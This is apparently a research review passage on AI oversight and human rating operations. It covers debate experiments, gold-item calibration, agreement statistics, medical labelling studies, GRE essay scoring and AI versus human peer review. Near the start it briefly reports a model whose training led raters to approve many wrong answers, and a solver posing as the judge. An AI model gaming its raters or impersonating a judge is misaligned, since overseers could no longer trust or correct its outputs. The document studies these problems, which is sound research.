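A small experiment described in an online forum post suggests that a debate opponent helps most when the judge can't adapt, because retraining the judge could provide much of the same benefit. The judge had to identify a picture from four of its 36 patches, which a stronger system chose. When the judge was frozen, a single adviser gave worse answers the harder it searched for persuasive patches, while accuracy with debate stayed level. When the judge learned from the patches the systems chose, the advantage of debate disappeared. On handwritten digits, the retrained judge was right 95.8% of the time with a single adviser and at most 92.3%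 with debate. The task is very different from judging written arguments.

That judge learned from the true label of every picture. For work without an answer key, the new labels have to come from people and are only as good as those people's judgement. After the model's training, Wen and colleagues' raters approved 48 to 70% of the wrong answers in the comparison. A judge retrained on their verdicts would have learned to accept many of the same answers. Retraining therefore needs raters with more time, better help or more skill than those whose approval the model was trained to get. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than retraining as models improve, because the critic gets stronger along with the solver.

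None of these experiments used live human raters as the training signal. Models or simple tests supplied the rewards, and even in Wen and colleagues' study, people judged only the model's outputs from before and after training. The time human raters would need is a serious obstacle in itself. Wells and colleagues needed 512 verdicts for each training step, or 51,200 for a run of 100 steps. At 11 minutes per verdict, the time Rahman and colleagues' judges took, people would need about 9,400 hours. People might also have different weaknesses from an AI judge. Most would probably notice a solver that poses as the judge in nearly every answer, but the students who tested programs missed faults that a fuller set of tests would have caught.

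## Rating operations that already check raters against experts or machines

Companies, testing bodies and journals rely on human raters, and many already compare them with experts or software. These operations show how raters behave under real rewards and rules, but they rarely show which answers were correct.

A calibrated operation usually begins with a written standard. Experts use it to label a set of examples, called gold items, and settle their disagreements. The operation then slips these items into the raters' ordinary work, tells raters how they did on them, and removes the worst raters or gives their votes less weight.

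### Writing the standard

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Forum AI, an AI model evaluation company where all five authors work. Forum AI uses its gold set to calibrate an AI judge instead of human raters, but the earlier steps are the same.

The work starts with interviews in which senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, judge actual AI answers and explain what they noticed and what would have changed their minds. A small team turns the transcripts into written criteria, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. Under one criterion for answers about the news, raters sort every cited source into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial. Under another, they judge whether a government controls the outlet. Russia's RT counts as state-controlled,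 but the publicly funded BBC doesn't, because it has editorial independence.

Other experts, most of whom didn't help write the criteria, then label a set of answers without seeing each other's verdicts. When they disagree, a senior expert decides. If they keep disagreeing over the same criterion, its wording is probably ambiguous and the team revises it. If they understand the criterion but hold different views, a larger group discusses the case and votes if necessary. Once the criteria are final, the team may adjust only the AI judge, so the team can't change the criteria to suit the judge.

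### Measuring whether the experts agree

Before it trusts the labels, Forum AI checks their inter-rater reliability, the extent to which people who rate the same items independently reach the same verdicts. Its measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is how often two verdicts on the same item differ, and $D_e$ is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

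Suppose two experts check 100 sources. Both flag 6 as state-controlled, both clear 90, and they disagree about 4. Flags make up 16 of their 200 verdicts, so two verdicts picked at random would differ about 15% of the time. The experts differ on 4% of sources, so alpha is 1 − 0.04/0.148, or 0.73. If they had flagged half of the sources and still disagreed about 4, alpha would be 0.92. They agree on 96% of sources in both cases, but alpha is lower in the first because verdicts are more likely to match by chance when nearly all of them are the same.

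Forum AI aims for an alpha of at least 0.67, a conventional minimum. The table shows results on items the team had not used to calibrate the judge.

| Criterion | Alpha between two experts | AI judge's macro-F1 against the settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Politically neutral answer | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.73 |

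Political lean missed the target. The 95% confidence intervals for state control (down to 0.52) and neutrality (down to 0.60) extend below the minimum of 0.67, so only the type of source clearly meets it.

Goldfarb and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, build a judge from a brief task description, without the experts' criteria or labels. This judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad little more than chance would predict, scoring 0.03 on a scale similar to alpha, against 0.79 for the judge with expert guidance. But nobody had told the agent what the experts counted as a bad source, so the test shows that their criteria contain choices a model wouldn't make by itself, not that those choices are right. Even the guided judge's rankings of whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' rankings.

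Goldfarb and colleagues accept that consensus isn't truth, and that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set a different standard. They cite 2009 research by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable where events follow regular patterns and experts get feedback on their judgements. Doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody later finds out whether an answer about politics was neutral.

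### Feedback, removal and weighted votes

Centaur Labs, a company that collects labels from people with medical knowledge, gives its raters gold items. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) used its platform to find faults in a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases. The 933 crowd workers cast 496,377 votes on whether each photograph belonged in the collection, whether pairs of photographs were near duplicates and whether the diagnosis on a photograph was clearly wrong. A few hundred gold items for each question gave the workers immediate feedback and helped to filter out careless or hostile workers.

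Gröger and colleagues then weighted the votes. Their model estimates an ability $c$ for each rater and a number $b$ for each item. The sign of $b$ gives the true answer, and its size shows how easy the item is. The chance that the rater votes yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-cb}}$$

A rater with $c = 0$ votes at random, so the model gives their votes no weight. A rater with $c = 2$ counts as much as four raters with $c = 0.5$, and a vote from a rater with a negative $c$ counts as evidence for the opposite choice. Like the other methods that infer accuracy from agreement, this one fails if most raters share a mistake.

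### How the mix of gold items changes raters' mistakes

Raters also learn from gold items how often to expect each answer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the six researchers work for Centaur Labs.

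Epping and colleagues had 290 participants judge whether white blood cells in images were blast cells, which in this task meant cancerous cells. A third of the images were gold items with feedback. Blast cells made up either 20% or 50% of the gold items, depending on the condition, and 20% of the other images in every condition. Some participants answered yes or no, and the others gave a probability with a slider. The researchers assigned participants to the conditions at random.

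When the gold items matched the real work, with 20% blast cells, individual raters missed about 35 to 40% of the blast cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. With balanced gold items, they missed fewer blast cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. Every gold label was correct in both conditions, so the mix of gold items can push raters towards one kind of mistake even when the labels are right.

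Representative gold items led to more misses than balanced ones. The prizes may partly explain this. Participants who answered yes or no competed on their accuracy on gold items, and someone who always said no would have scored 80% on the representative set but only 50% on the balanced one. Earlier studies found the same tendency to miss rare things, known as the prevalence effect, in airport baggage screening and radiology.

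Which mix of gold items is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose one rater misses 37% of blast cells and raises false alarms on 12% of healthy cells, while another makes each mistake 25% of the time. Among 1,000 images with 200 blast cells, the first rater misses 74 and raises 96 false alarms, while the second misses only 50 but raises 200 false alarms. Both would score about 75% on gold items split evenly between blast and healthy cells, but on the real work the first is 83% accurate and the second 75%. Epping and colleagues therefore recommend two gold sets. One matches the real work and is used to measure raters, and the other is used for feedback, with a mix chosen to counter the more harmful mistake.

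Adding more raters may not help. In an earlier laboratory study, which Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students knew that only 10% of the images showed blast cells, and they missed 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most of them shared the same bias.

### Recalibrating one rater or the whole group

A slider shows how far each rater's probabilities are from the truth, which allows a correction afterwards. Epping and colleagues used

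$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = s\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $f$ is the corrected one, and $s$ and $b$ come from answers on the gold items. With $s = 1$ and $b = 1.1$, the correction triples the odds and turns 30% into 56%.

They fitted these numbers for each rater separately, averaged the corrected answers of nine raters, and then fitted the correction again to the averages. The table gives the results for the condition in which 20% of the gold items were blast cells.

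| Method | Blast cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One rater, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Majority of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% | |
| Average of nine corrected raters | about 55% | |
| The same average, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting raters individually led to more missed blast cells. Someone who judged 200 images, the minimum for a prize, saw about 67 gold items, of which only about 13 were blast cells, which is little data for fitting two parameters. More fundamentally, if only 20% of cells are blast cells, an unsure rater with well-calibrated confidence will seldom go above 50%, so a 50% cut-off classifies most of the cells that rater is unsure about as not blast cells.

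Averaging keeps this caution, even though several raters' doubts together are strong evidence. If two independent raters each move from 20% to 40%, their combined evidence justifies 64%, but their average is still 40%. In one of Epping and colleagues' examples, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blast cells. The second correction, fitted to the gold items, raised those averages above 50%.

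Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on the labels. Models trained on the yes-or-no majorities missed 24% of blast cells, so they inherited most of the raters' bias. Models trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest in that condition. The experiment covered one task and made blast cells rare partly by using rotated copies of the same healthy cells. Other rare events may need a different mix.

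### When the experts disagree

Not every label in the skin study could be settled as firmly. Three dermatologists with more than five years of practice checked 400 items for each question, and Gröger and colleagues compared the dermatologists' majority verdict with the crowd's.

| Question | Alpha among the dermatologists | Crowd matched their majority |
|---|---|---|
| Are these near duplicates? | 0.91 | 96% |
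| Does this photograph belong? | 0.60 | 96% |
| Is the diagnosis clearly wrong? | 0.42 | 67% |

The 0.60 is uncertain because few photographs were out of place. The 0.42 is more troubling because the instructions asked only about clear errors, to avoid borderline cases.

The crowd disagreed with the dermatologists' majority verdict on a third of the diagnoses, but the dermatologists also often disagreed with each other. If the dermatologists flagged between a third and half of the diagnoses, an alpha of 0.42 means that two dermatologists agreed on average on only about 71 to 74% of all the diagnoses, which is not far above the crowd's agreement with the majority. The majority verdict also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all dermatologists would call a particular diagnosis clearly wrong, two random panels of three would reach the same verdict only 54% of the time. On such a diagnosis,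 a rater who disagrees with the panel's majority may be no less accurate than one who agrees with it.

The voting model estimated a much lower error rate, 8.4% of its verdicts on diagnoses. Part of the gap may come from the dermatologists' sample, which covered the full range from clear to doubtful cases.

Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates several sources of variation in labels, including difficult items, raters' fixed habits, temporary lapses from causes such as tiredness, and defensible differences in interpretation. It uses data on 500 pairs of sentences, in which four people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first and explained why. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

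Raters' odds of departing from the group's consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items than on others. Some of this difference comes from how Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity, which was partly from the pattern of labels. But when they counted a label as an error only if the rater later rejected it, the odds of error were about a third lower on ambiguous items.

Chew and colleagues also propose telling the two situations apart by looking at who accepts whose explanations. If the same items confuse everyone, it is reasonable to assume a single correct answer. If certain people consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, the task probably has several defensible answers. Marking down a rater for giving one of them would teach conformity, so an operation should either leave such items out of its gold set or accept each defensible answer.

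### Software that checks essay raters

The GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school, includes essays that human raters score on a scale of up to 6. Its owner, Educational Testing Service (ETS), uses calibration sets to decide whether raters may score. According to *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, a study of 46 experienced raters, these sets help control drift, a gradual change in how raters apply the criteria. They test whether a rater can score accurately at every point of the scale, including scores that may be rare.

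ETS also has a program, e-rater, that scores essays. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes how ETS used it to check human raters. One person scored each essay, and that score stood if e-rater's was close enough. If not, a second person scored the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. If those differed by more than a point, a third person read it too.

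According to PowerScore, a test-preparation company, a half-point gap between the human and e-rater scores brings in a second rater. A human 4 would stand if e-rater gave 4.3. If e-rater gave 3.2 and the second rater gave 5, the candidate would get the average of the two human scores, 4.5. If the second rater gave 2, a third would read the essay.

E-rater's score never counted towards the result. A mistake by e-rater therefore led to an extra reading, unless the human rater had made the same mistake, in which case nobody reread the essay. On the GRE in use before 2012, e-rater and human raters gave noticeably different average scores to essays from some demographic groups, and this arrangement kept the differences out of candidates' results. A person scored every essay, whereas Jain and colleagues' system sent people only the sentences the AI was unsure about.

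Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, tested the effect of deliberately biasing the program to imitate training on essays from weaker candidates. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed with all-human scoring more closely than before. The extra readings probably explain this, since an average of two human scores is more reliable than a single score.

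Researchers at ETS, including Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), later argued for combining human and machine scores. Another test-preparation guide, PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, describes such a rule, in which the candidate gets the average of the two scores when they closely agree. If ETS now works this way, a bias in e-rater that is too small to trigger a second reading can directly affect the result.

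### AI and human reviewers of the same papers

Peer reviewers are expert raters with no settled standard. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Comparing an AI reviewer's verdict with a human's therefore reveals little. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, not the Kim and colleagues who measured shared errors) compared individual criticisms instead.

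Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The official reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest. The models could read each paper's supplementary files and code, search the web, and raise at most five points each. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, then whether it had enough evidence, dropping any that failed a step.

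| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, fully significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The best human reviewers were right more often than any model, but GPT-5.2 scored higher overall because its correct criticisms were more important. This is probably partly because GPT-5.2 could raise only five points and so had to choose the most important, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine and sometimes mentioned typos. The ratings include 544 fully successful criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 from GPT-5.2.

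The models' clearest advantage was in significance, which was also the least reliable measurement because the scientists agreed on it least. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time.

The scientists praised the models for checking statistics and for reading submitted code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because of the time it takes. Their most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The detail was missing, but physicists at the CERN laboratory normally keep it within the collaboration. The models also overlooked things the papers included. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution for ignoring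 a known bias that the paper corrects with an equation.

Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism in 20.9% of the possible pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find the matches among about 65,000 pairs, then corrected its count with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using error rates measured on only 164 pairs. At those rates, about half of the matches it found between human reviewers would have been false, so the 3.4% could easily be off by a point or two, which is too little to close the gap with the 20.9% for AI reviewers.

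Three AI reviewers together raised 46% of the human criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched no human criticism, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing one human reviewer with one AI would therefore add a different view, but replacing all the human reviewers would lose many views.

Kim and colleagues then tried to replace the 45 scientists with an AI assessor, so that others could test new models cheaply. The leading models they tested agreed with a scientist about as often as another scientist did. But the assessor judged 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well evidenced, compared with 60% for the scientists. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The assessor and the scientists may not have judged the same criticisms, but gaps of 29 points for one model and 3 for the other suggest a bias that the overall agreement rate does not show. Fiedler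 warned of the same problem when one judge marks several models.

### What field data can measure

Researchers can use a working operation to study how people respond to a leaderboard or whether raters drift over months, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But an operation that checks every rater has no unchecked group for comparison, and raters who leave may differ from those who stay. Epping and colleagues could attribute the change in misses to the gold items because they assigned users at random. Kim and colleagues mention a similar randomized trial at ICLR, another AI conference, in which an AI agent encouraged reviewers to write more specific comments. The trial covered more than 20,000 reviews in 2025.

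Random assignment doesn't supply the correct answers, however. More specific reviews can still be wrong about the paper, and closer agreement among essay raters can mean that they share a bias. Later events sometimes provide an independent check, but usually for only some of the cases. For example, a university can compare essay scores with later grades only for the students it admitted.
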